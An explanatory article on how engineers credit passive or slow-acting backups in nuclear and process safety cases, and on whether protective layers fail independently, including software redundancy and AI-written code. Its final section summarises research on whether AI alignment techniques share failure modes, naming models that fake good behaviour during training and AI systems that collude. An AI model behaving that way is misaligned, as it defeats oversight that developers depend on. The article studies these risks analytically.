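# Crediting passive or slow-acting backups in defence-in-depth safety arguments

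## What does it mean to credit a passive or slow backup?

Engineers credit a safeguard when they count on it in a safety argument to lower the estimated risk. The practice is common in nuclear power, the process industries and aviation. A passive backup works through gravity, structure or stored energy, with little or no outside power, signal or human action. A slow backup takes effect minutes, hours or days after the fault, and may be an operator, a portable pump or a later correction. Either can back up a fast active system, which must detect a fault and then act on it. Both are difficult to credit because the designer must decide what the backup's presence allows in the rest of the plant.

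### A tank above a reactor

The AP1000, a pressurised water reactor from the American company Westinghouse, has a large tank of borated water inside its containment building. The water cools the fuel, and the boron absorbs neutrons, which suppresses the chain reaction. The bottom of the tank sits slightly above the pipes that carry coolant around the reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual *Passive Core Cooling System* describes what happens if one of those pipes breaks. Pressure in the coolant system falls as coolant escapes through the break and automatic valves vent the system. Explosive charges open valves in the line from the tank. One-way check valves then open once the pressure in the reactor drops below the pressure of the water from the tank, and the water flows down into the reactor without a pump.

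The same plant also has pumps, and standby diesel generators to drive them. May the pumps be weaker because the tank is there?

The AP1000's passive systems allowed some relaxation of the requirements on its active equipment, though less than the phrase "passive safety" might suggest. The NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, a chapter of its review of the design, classes nearly all the equipment that runs on alternating current as "non-safety-related", although many of the same systems are safety-related in older plants. The licensing accident analysis generally takes no credit for this equipment. But the active pumps are still the first line of defence in ordinary upsets. The passive systems should cope for 72 hours without operators or outside help, after which the active equipment may have to refill them or take over. The NRC staff also concluded that remaining doubts about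 passive performance made the active systems more important as a backup, and kept some of that equipment under oversight.

### Credit, safety cases and defence in depth

A backup is credited when the safety argument relies on it, so a diesel generator in perfect working order gets no credit if the argument doesn't rely on it. The US regulatory term "safety-related" is close to "credited" in ordinary use. The NRC's *Safety-related* applies the term to equipment and procedures "relied upon to remain functional" during and after design-basis events, the accidents a plant's designers must provide for. In practice there are degrees, since US regulations now also include a class of equipment that is "non-safety-related but safety-significant", according to the eCFR, the government's online edition.

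In a modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, helium carries heat out of the core during normal operation. However, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), the safety case for such a design does not credit active circulation of the helium, or even assume that the helium is present. Heat can instead leave through the vessel wall into the surrounding structure and, in most designs, the earth.

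That argument is the safety case, which *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies safety at each stage of an installation's life. Readers should be able to trace its claims through arguments to evidence. It should also identify the testing and maintenance it relies on, so whoever credits the tank has to keep inspecting it. ONR adds that producing a safety case does not by itself make a plant safe, because somebody has to carry out what the case requires. The principles are still a draft. ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) set 18 September 2026 as the deadline for comments and December 2026 as the target for the final version.

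The argument usually takes the form of defence in depth. This began as the idea of placing several physical barriers between radioactive material and the environment: the fuel itself, its metal cladding, the wall of the coolant system, and the containment building. It now also covers the equipment and procedures that protect those barriers. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2005) sets out five levels of defence.

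| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Complementary measures; accident management |
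| 5 | Limit the harm from a significant release | Off-site emergency response |

If one level fails, the next comes into play. This works only if the first failure does not also impair the next level. The IAEA therefore calls independence between levels crucial, but asks for it only "to the extent practicable". That qualification matters because real plants share buildings, power supplies and staff.

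The levels classify safeguards by purpose and leave open how they work. The AP1000's tank belongs at level 3, but a passive structure such as fuel cladding serves from level 1 onward, and ONR expects a mixture of passive, active and manual measures across the levels. Slow human responses are mostly at levels 4 and 5.

### Inherent, passive and active safety

ONR distinguishes "inherently safe" from "passively safe", though people often use the terms interchangeably. An inherently safe design removes the hazard or makes the harm impossible. The standard example comes from the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991): a plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong in an accident, because no component has to work to prevent one. So strong a definition hardly ever applies to a whole plant. A power reactor holds radioactive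 material that keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and the IAEA judged it apparently impossible to eliminate every such hazard at a practical size. Its 2023 terminology still discourages calling an entire plant "inherently safe". It also discourages "walk away safe", which might suggest that the staff could leave.

Where the hazard remains, engineers have to guard against it, and the guard may be passive or active. The IAEA's test is whether a safeguard needs anything from outside. To go from its normal state to its protective one, a system needs something to trigger the change, something to power it, and the means to carry on afterwards. A system that supplies all of these for itself is passive. Since few systems meet the test completely, the document has four categories, running from most to least passive:

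- **A:** nothing moves, neither parts nor fluid. Fuel cladding and hardened buildings are examples.
- **B:** fluid moves, but no mechanical parts do. Hot water rises, cool water sinks, and the circulation carries heat away.
- **C:** mechanical parts move, but the process itself pushes them. Relief valves belong here, as do tanks of pressurised water that discharge through check valves.
- **D:** an outside signal starts the system, which then runs passively. The energy for starting it must come from a store such as a battery, and manual starting is ruled out.

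By these criteria, the AP1000's gravity-fed tank falls in category D, the least passive of the four, because an automatic signal must first open the explosive valves. A second tank, on the roof of the building around the containment, is also in category D. Westinghouse's *AP1000 station blackout* explains that water from this tank runs down over the steel containment vessel by gravity, but only after instruments detect the need and open the valves.

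The categories grew out of a disagreement. An early draft defined "passive" as having no moving parts, with a footnote of exceptions. On review, the drafters readily accepted rupture discs (thin plates that burst at a set pressure) as passive, but some objected to check valves, mainly because they doubted the valves were reliable enough. The group decided to classify components by principle of operation and leave reliability out of the definition, since either kind of component can be reliable or unreliable depending on its design, manufacture and maintenance.

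That was probably the right choice, but it means that calling a system "passive" doesn't guarantee that it will work. The IAEA warned that passivity "is not synonymous with reliability or availability", and that passive devices can still fail through mechanical faults or deliberate human interference. *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018), from WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, adds a physical reason for caution, which is that gravity and density differences drive flow only weakly. A gas pocket in a pipe or a stiff check valve may hardly affect a pumped flow but may stop a gravity-driven one altogether. Systems that rely on these weak forces may therefore work only within a narrow range of conditions.

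The meaning of "passive" also varies. WENRA found no clear definition in international standards. The IAEA's 2023 terminology still calls the four categories of passivity the most common reference, but its own definition of a passive system allows manual starting, which category D excluded.

Regulators are known to prefer passive safety. ONR's draft ranks passive measures first, then active systems that start automatically, then active systems that somebody must bring into service, and last administrative measures, such as rules and procedures, on the grounds that measures higher in the order are generally more reliable. The ranking is a sensible rule for choosing between designs on paper, but it is not evidence that a particular tank works, and a designer who wants credit for the tank still has to show that it does. ONR also notes that providing a measure high on the list does not rule out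 providing lower ones, such as the pumps, where they contribute to defence in depth. Operators can adjust active systems, and the IAEA thought this more precise control might be especially desirable in managing an accident.

### Fast and slow

Whether a safeguard is passive or active does not determine how quickly it acts or how long it lasts. There are fast and slow systems of both kinds.

| | Fast | Slow or long-lasting |
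|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | A relief valve, which opens as soon as pressure exceeds its setting | A cooling tank, which drains by gravity over a long period |
| **Active** | An automatic trip, which shuts a plant down when instruments detect a fault | An operator, who reads the alarms, works out the cause and starts a pump |

The AP1000 has both fast and slow passive systems. Its accumulators, tanks of water under compressed nitrogen, deliver a very high flow as soon as reactor pressure drops below their own, and they empty within minutes. A large gravity-fed tank delivers a lower flow for much longer. In a large pipe break, the designers count on the accumulators to begin refilling the reactor vessel, a pair of smaller tanks to finish covering the core, and the large tank to provide cooling after that. Each system is credited with a function during a particular period, so more water in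 the large tank would not make up for a missing accumulator.

Deciding whether to credit a slow backup means comparing the time available with the time required. The time available is how long there is before harm can no longer be prevented. The time required is how long the backup needs to detect the fault, decide, act and take effect. Designers can lengthen the time available. ONR asks that any fault which moves a plant towards danger should do so slowly, and the IAEA uses "grace period" for the time during which a safety function holds without any action by staff. A passive system that lasts 72 hours therefore also gives a slow human response time to work.

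### Adding a backup and substituting one

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant's pumps fail on one demand in 1,000, a demand being an occasion when the plant needs them. The owner keeps all the existing protection and adds a tank that fails on one demand in 100. If the pumps and tank fail independently, which is a big assumption, both will fail on one demand in 100,000, a hundredth as often as the pumps alone.

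Now the owner replaces the pumps with cheaper ones that fail on one demand in ten. Pumps and tank together fail on one demand in 1,000, the same rate as at the start. This is substitution, and it removes all the protection that the tank added. It can be reasonable, since the plant is no more dangerous than it was originally and costs less to run. But the plant is more dangerous than it was originally if the estimate for the tank was wrong and the tank really fails on one demand in ten.

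| | Tank as good as estimated | Tank ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Original pumps, no tank** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Original pumps plus tank** | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Cheaper pumps plus tank** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

With the original pumps, the mistake only means that the tank adds less safety than expected. With the cheaper pumps, it leaves the plant ten times more likely to lose its cooling on a demand than it was with the original pumps and no tank. So a backup that replaces existing protection needs much better evidence than one that adds to it.

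Substitution occurs whenever someone relaxes something else because of the backup, even if no equipment is replaced and the safety case doesn't record the connection. An owner might keep the old pumps but cite the tank as a reason to test them less often, put fewer operators on a shift, or run the plant at higher power.

Adding a backup without crediting it also carries risks, though of a different kind. A passive feature that operates when it isn't needed can itself do damage. WENRA mentions loss of pressure in the reactor's main cooling circuit and loss of containment integrity. Active systems can also disturb the conditions that passive ones depend on. An uncredited backup therefore still needs a check that it does no harm, but it doesn't need proof that it will work every time, because nothing else relies on it.

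The AP1000 combined substitution with some of the benefit of addition. Passive systems took over the credited role that pumps and diesels have in older plants, while the pumps and diesels were kept under lighter requirements. Such a trade is defensible when the evidence for the backup is strong enough to support the part of the safety argument that used to rely on other systems. It is harder to defend when a failure develops faster than the backup can respond, when the backup already has a hidden fault, or when an adversary is trying to defeat it.

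## How much risk reduction can a backup be given, and do layers fail independently?

The invented pumps and tank failed together on one demand in 100,000 only because the calculation multiplied their failure probabilities as if the failures were independent. Chemical plants base decisions on the same multiplication, in a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). LOPA assigns each safeguard a probability of failing on demand and sets conditions the safeguard must meet before that figure can be used.

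Operating companies developed LOPA in the 1990s as a quick form of risk assessment, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) published a book setting out the method in 2001. LOPA estimates are deliberately rough, usually to the nearest power of ten, and conservative rules are supposed to compensate.

### Layer of protection analysis, step by step

In its training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, the engineering firm Kenexis works through an example involving a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling them. The analysis covers one accident at a time, in this case the column bursting from too much internal pressure.

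1. **Set a target.** This is the highest frequency the company will tolerate for an accident of that severity. Kenexis uses 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills one person, 1 in a million for several deaths and 1 in 10,000 for a severe injury. The column's target is 1 in 100,000.
2. **Estimate how often the trouble starts.** A pressure controller fails and starts to close a valve that it should keep open. Kenexis puts this at 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
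3. **Multiply by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each safeguard that qualifies.** The column has a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01. Kenexis gives no credit in this accident to the operator or to the ordinary control system. The result is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one burst column in 1,000 years.
4. **Compare the result with the target.** The column would burst 100 times too often, so it needs another layer with a PFD of 0.01 or better.

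Kenexis proposes an automatic trip to fill the gap. If two of three pressure sensors read too high, the trip closes two valves, either of which can cut off the heat. With the trip, the frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year, which just meets the target.

Once they have qualified, LOPA treats the active trip and the passive relief valve the same way, and each cuts the estimated risk a hundredfold.

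### What counts as a layer

Kenexis sets four conditions for a safeguard. It must be specific, meaning designed to prevent the particular accident being considered. It must be independent of whatever started the accident and of the other layers. It must be dependable enough to cut the risk at least tenfold, and auditable, so that the plant can keep checking that it works. CCPS lists seven attributes, including protection against unauthorised changes and a formal process for authorised ones.

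"Functionality" is probably the most important CCPS attribute for slow backups. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, explains in *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* (2018) that this means a layer has to respond within the time required, in every operating mode in which the accident could happen. It also notes that a safeguard may qualify for one accident and not for another. For example, a relief valve does nothing about a leaking pipe.

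Several safeguards that people often count don't qualify for credit. Kenexis excludes training and preventive maintenance, and counts the operator only once per accident, however many alarms there are. Primatech gives no credit for an operator correcting a mistake that started the accident if the same operator made it. A pump doesn't count as protection against a power cut if it runs on the power that failed.

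A safeguard that qualifies gets a standard value. The table grades automatic trips by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level spans a tenfold range of PFD, and Kenexis credits a trip with the worst value in its range.

| Safeguard | PFD that Kenexis credits |
|---|---|
| Operator responding to an alarm | 0.1 |
| Two check valves, clean fluid | 0.1 |
| Spring-loaded relief valve, clean fluid | 0.01 |
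| Rupture disc, clean fluid | 0.01 |
| Automatic trip, SIL 1 | 0.1 |
| Automatic trip, SIL 2 | 0.01 |
| Automatic trip, SIL 3 | 0.001 |

Passive devices get no extra credit for being passive. A pair of check valves gets no more credit than an operator with an alarm, and the best trips get ten times as much as a relief valve. The "clean fluid" condition matters because deposits can block a valve. The operator's figure of 0.1 assumes a proper alarm, someone always there to hear it, training, and about 20 minutes to act.

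The table doesn't include dikes, the walls around storage tanks that hold back spills. Kenexis treats dikes as reducing the consequences of an accident, whereas the safeguards above reduce its likelihood. A dike can keep a spill from spreading, but it can't stop the tank from overflowing. So an analyst who credits a dike against a widespread spill still has to count the spill inside the wall as a separate accident with its own target.

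### When one cause defeats both layers

The column meets its target only if the relief valve is no more likely to fail when the trip has failed than at any other time. Suppose the valve fails in 20% of the cases where the trip has failed, as might happen if sticky deposits block both the valve's inlet and the narrow pipes that connect the trip's sensors to the column. The frequency becomes 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000 a year. This is twenty times the original estimate and would exceed even the looser target for a severe injury.

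| Relief valve's failure rate when the trip has failed | Burst columns per year |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row the relief valve might as well not be there.

The separate records of the two devices wouldn't reveal the problem. Each can still fail on exactly 1% of demands overall, because the trip fails so rarely that the valve's poor performance on those occasions hardly affects its average. Someone would have to record joint failures, and at a rate of 2 in 10,000 a year, a single column would go about 5,000 years between them. A plant therefore can't measure the most important number in the calculation from its own experience.

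In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards at once. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors, describes four kinds of link that can lead to this. Safeguards may share a service, such as electricity or cooling water; a location, so that one fire reaches them all; a working principle, and hence a weakness; or people, who make the same mistake in designing or maintaining each of them. ONR describes a generating site where inadequate inspection and maintenance let corrosion spread through a large number of safety systems, some so badly that there was debate about whether they would still work. AI developers may also have safeguards that share people. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a developer that plans to monitor incidents, revise its safety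 case and take a dangerous system offline, but may rely on the same team and budget for all three.

When an analyst suspects that several layers share a common cause of failure, Primatech's rule is to take credit for only one of them and, to be conservative, to choose the one with the highest PFD. For the column, this gives 1 in 1,000 a year. That is five times too pessimistic if the true figure for the valve is 20%, but the analyst can apply the rule without knowing the true figure.

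For sets of identical components, engineers often use a finer tool called the beta factor. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables its twins as well. If each of two identical trips has a PFD of p, the chance that both fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures from shared causes, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 10%, the terms are 0.001 and 0.00008, so both trips fail on about one demand in 900. If the trips failed independently, both would fail on one demand in 10,000. Adding a third identical trip shrinks the second term to almost nothing but leaves the first unchanged. Further copies therefore add little protection, and improving the system requires reducing β, for example by using a different design or putting the trips in different rooms.

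ONR deals with the same problem by limiting the reliability an operator can normally claim for a single system, however many redundant parts it has. The limit is typically between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100,000. A plant that needs higher reliability should have a second system of a different kind. But different kinds of system can still fail together. ONR cites the 2011 Fukushima accident as a single event that disrupted all the safety systems, however diverse or well separated they were.

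### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Software is a good place to study how much independence diversity provides, because researchers can have many people write the same program and then run every version on the same million inputs. N-version programming uses such versions as backups for one another. Several teams work separately from one specification, all the programs run at once, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Some supporters argued that each program could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, since the vote would make up the difference. This substitution depends entirely on the programs failing independently.

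Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

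But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 inputs on which two or more programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a software engineering blog post.

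The students had gone wrong in the same places without copying one another, and the common faults analysed by then all turned up at both universities. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees when the other two lie on the same side and 180 degrees when they lie on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but whenever the second failed, so did the first. Experience didn't help much. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that others had too.

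Knight and Leveson concluded from this that multiplying the programs' failure rates makes a system look safer than it is. They didn't conclude that voting is useless, and they had tested only one application, with programs of about 300 to 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming objected anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had misdescribed their work.

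The experiment could detect dependence because the programs failed often enough to count. Independence is much harder to show for very reliable programs. Butler and Finelli argued in their NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

### Why independent work doesn't give independent failures

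The explanation most researchers now accept goes back to a 1985 model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee. Some demands are harder than others. If one program fails on a demand, that demand is likely to be a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

An invented example reproduces the 20% from the distillation column. Suppose that 5% of demands are hard, and that each of two safeguards fails on 20% of hard demands, independently of the other, and never on easy ones. Each then fails on 1% of all demands (5% × 20%). Both fail on 0.2% (5% × 20% × 20%), twenty times the 0.01% given by multiplying 1% by 1%. The safeguards share no parts or designer, but they fail together more often than that multiplication predicts because the same demands are hard for both.

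Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a general rule for a model that builds software and another that checks it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the two tend to do badly on the same cases. Ghanem adds that belonging to separate organisations is no longer strong evidence of independence if both organisations use models with similar training. He proposes comparing how often the checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 would mean independence. He acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this across building, defending and testing together. Two experiments in 2026 measured something close to it for programs written by AI systems.

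### The experiment repeated with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, language models with tools for writing and running code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

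The gap is probably wider than those totals suggest, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the other programs account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Among the Pascal programs alone, Ron and colleagues expected about 3 joint failures and found 419.

Using a different language or agent didn't make the programs fail independently. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of the 146 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too big when the triangle has an obtuse angle. Ron and colleagues mostly blame weaknesses in the specification, and they identify a real ambiguity about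 angles, but the circle fault as they describe it is a mistake in geometry.

Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs and took each trio's majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. They call this strong evidence for N-version programming with agents.

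However, all the failures came from about a third of the trios. Those trios failed about 416 times each on average, roughly as often as a typical faulty program on its own. If three programs each failed 400 times in a million and did so independently, they would outvote the right answer less than once in a million. Voting therefore did almost nothing when at least two members of a trio shared the common mistake, but worked well otherwise. The evidence is also limited because the experiment used a single specification and made only one attempt for each combination of agent, model and language.

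Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader study, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they found that a majority vote among three programs delivered 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and a vote among five delivered 44%. The proportion of problems solved completely rose only from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five.

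Where the diversity came from made a large difference.

| Source of the three programs | Share of the expected gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same language | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% |

Asking one model three times is therefore a poor way to get a second opinion, and rewording the request barely helps. The best pairing of models reached 59% with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination beat the strongest single model, which was right on 98% of problems by itself and 97% in its best pairing.

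Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary ones. A backup has to deal with whatever the first layer couldn't, so its performance on ordinary demands may be a poor guide to how well it will work when needed. They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the patterns came from the same misconception, so a reviewer who saw only the test results would have thought the programs were diverse.

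The twelve models didn't include the largest available, and some were old by 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Nogueira and colleagues expect real software to be worse, because contest problems at least have clear specifications. That seems plausible, though they haven't tested it.

In the experiments from 1986 to 2026, using separate software versions helped on average, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict. None of these experiments involved a relief valve or a tank. A spring and an electronic trip may well share fewer weaknesses than two programs written from one specification, but a safety case would need to demonstrate that for the specific devices.

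### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Is the multiplication ever safe? Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought they could plausibly claim that all of it was correct. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much credit a backup like this can be given.

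They asked how likely the backup is to contain any design fault that could ever cause a critical failure, rather than how often it fails. A backup without such a fault is "perfect" in their sense. It can be inelegant or miss some details of its specification, but it must never fail dangerously because of its design, however long it runs.

The argument goes as follows. The reactor is unprotected only if both systems fail on the same demand. A perfect backup never fails, so this can happen only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Now assume the worst about an imperfect backup, namely that it fails every time the main system does. The chance of losing both is then at most the chance that the main system fails on this demand *and* the backup is imperfect. Those two things are independent, because the backup either had a fault before the demand arrived or it didn't. A hard demand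 can make both systems more likely to fail, but it can't put a fault into a design that had none. So

chance that both fail ≤ p(main system fails) × p(backup is imperfect)

Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup is imperfect. Then both fail on at most one demand in 100,000, and this bound doesn't require an estimate of how far their failures overlap.

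The bound gives no credit to a backup with a known flaw, even one that shows up only once in a million demands, because the probability that such a backup is imperfect is 1. A single failure in testing invalidates the claim that the backup may be perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say the backup must then be replaced entirely. The evidence they have in mind includes mathematical proof that the design is correct, which is realistic only for a very simple backup.

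Some dependence also survives in the minds of the assessors, who don't know either probability for certain. If they see the main system fail in testing, they may start to wonder whether its designers misunderstood what the plant needs, and whether the backup's designers did too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a separate probability, C, for faults common to both systems:

chance that both fail ≤ C + p(main system fails) × p(backup is imperfect)

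They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, in line with the limits that British assessors place on such claims. In the example this doubles the result to 2 in 100,000. No improvement to either system can bring the total below C.

Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of the calculation. This matters a great deal for passive equipment, because a relief valve with a flawless design can still rust shut. Their argument can support the claim that a valve or tank would work as designed, but the chance that it has already failed unnoticed needs a separate estimate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, later extended the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

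Even so, the argument is a good reason to keep a backup simple. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives similar advice for machines that use an AI-based sensor. The guard that checks the sensor needs stronger assurance than the sensor, so leaving AI out of the guard is a reasonable choice. The guard and sensor also shouldn't rely on the same input data stream.

### Do methods for aligning AI share their failures?

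AI developers often describe their safety work as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the layers fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail at once one time in ten billion. If they always failed together, all ten would fail 10% of the time, which is no better than using one technique.

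Dung and Mai took seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model does the rating according to written principles
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge
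- representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems, and the combined result trains a stronger one
- "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own

They then considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique and judged, case by case, which techniques were vulnerable.

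| Condition | Techniques that Dung and Mai mark as vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification (debate unclear) |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
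| Narrow training produces broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical entries, and RLHF differs from them only in being safe from collusion. These techniques are also the easiest to add to current training methods, so developers are most likely to combine the layers that overlap most. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only dangerous generalisation is marked against both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on that combination, but it is still unclear whether debate works in practice and whether the two techniques are compatible.

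The table records the judgement of two authors, who call it exploratory and highly uncertain. Some of the judgements are unclear even within the paper. For instance, the table does not mark amplification as vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. A mark means only that a technique has a "non-negligible" chance of failing under the condition, which could be 1% or 90%, so two techniques with the same mark might fail together often or hardly ever. The first condition differs in kind from the rest because it explains why a developer might not use a technique at all.

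The biggest limitation of Dung and Mai's analysis for crediting backups is its choice of techniques. All seven shape the model itself. Dung and Mai deliberately exclude monitoring and other controls that limit the harm if training has failed, which are closer to what an engineer would call a backup. Their analysis is a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, but it can't provide the figure to use instead. That would require a count of joint failures like the one Knight and Leveson made.

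## When do nuclear regulators accept passive systems in place of active ones?

In the early 1990s, the NRC had to decide how to treat two reactor designs that relied on gravity for cooling: Westinghouse's AP600, the forerunner of the AP1000, and the simplified boiling water reactor (SBWR). Designers had little operating experience with such systems and hadn't yet fully verified how they would perform, so nobody could look up a failure probability for them as an analyst using LOPA can for a relief valve.

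The NRC staff worked out much of the policy with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which was writing requirements for passive plants. *Consolidation of SECY-94-084 and SECY-95-132* (Crutchfield, 1995) brought the agreed positions together in one memorandum. The analysis of design-basis accidents credited only passive systems with cooling the reactor, as it later did for the AP1000. Designers had to identify which non-safety pumps and generators still mattered to safety, and the NRC would oversee those.

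### Seventy-two hours

One of EPRI's main requirements for passive systems was that they work for 72 hours without operators or outside help. These systems have no pumps, and their valves run on batteries or compressed air or open under water pressure, so the systems don't need the plant's alternating-current (AC) supply.

After a shutdown, the passive heat-removal system transfers the core's remaining heat to a pool, which holds enough water for about 72 hours without refilling. After that, EPRI's requirements allow the safety of the fuel to depend on operators and outside help, but only if the operators' actions are simple and unambiguous and the help is easy to arrange.

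The NRC staff didn't accept 72 hours for everything. EPRI wanted to use the same period for keeping the control room habitable, with bottled air to keep radioactive material out. The staff replied that some accidents could last much longer and that analysts had typically assumed 30 days. They accepted bottled air for the first three days, with connections for portable air supplies afterwards. They also rejected a proposal to allow operators higher radiation doses to the skin and thyroid and give them breathing apparatus, because wearing the apparatus for long periods would probably impair their work.

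### Removing the pumps from the calculation

The NRC and EPRI agreed on five reasons for keeping a non-safety system under oversight. The system qualifies if the plant relies on it to do any of the following:

- meet NRC rules for certain events beyond the design basis, such as a total loss of AC power or a failure of the reactor to shut down when it should
- keep the plant safe after 72 hours, or deal with an earthquake
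- keep the estimated frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million
- meet the NRC's goal for how well the containment performs in a severe accident
- prevent systems from interfering with one another in ways that threaten safety

To check the core-damage and release figures, the designer carries out a "focused" risk assessment:

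1. Build a full risk assessment of the plant that includes every system, active and passive.
2. Keep the same list of events that could start an accident, at the same frequencies.
3. Remove the non-safety systems from the plant's response to each event, along with the AC power that supports them.
4. Recalculate the frequencies of core damage and large release, to see whether the passive systems are enough without help.
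5. If they aren't, put active systems back until the plant meets the figures. The NRC can then require oversight of the systems the designer had to put back.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant needs emergency cooling once in ten years and its passive systems fail on one demand in 2,000. Core damage then occurs once in 20,000 years, and the plant meets the safety target without its pumps. If the passive systems fail on one demand in 500, core damage occurs once in 5,000 years, which is too often. Adding a pump that works nine times in ten reduces this to once in 50,000 years, provided the pump and the passive systems fail independently. The pump then comes under regulatory oversight because the plant needs it to meet the target.

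The assessment still relies on active systems to prevent ordinary upsets from turning into demands on the passive ones. The NRC therefore made non-safety equipment subject to oversight if the plant needs it to keep the events that trigger those demands as rare as the assessment assumes.

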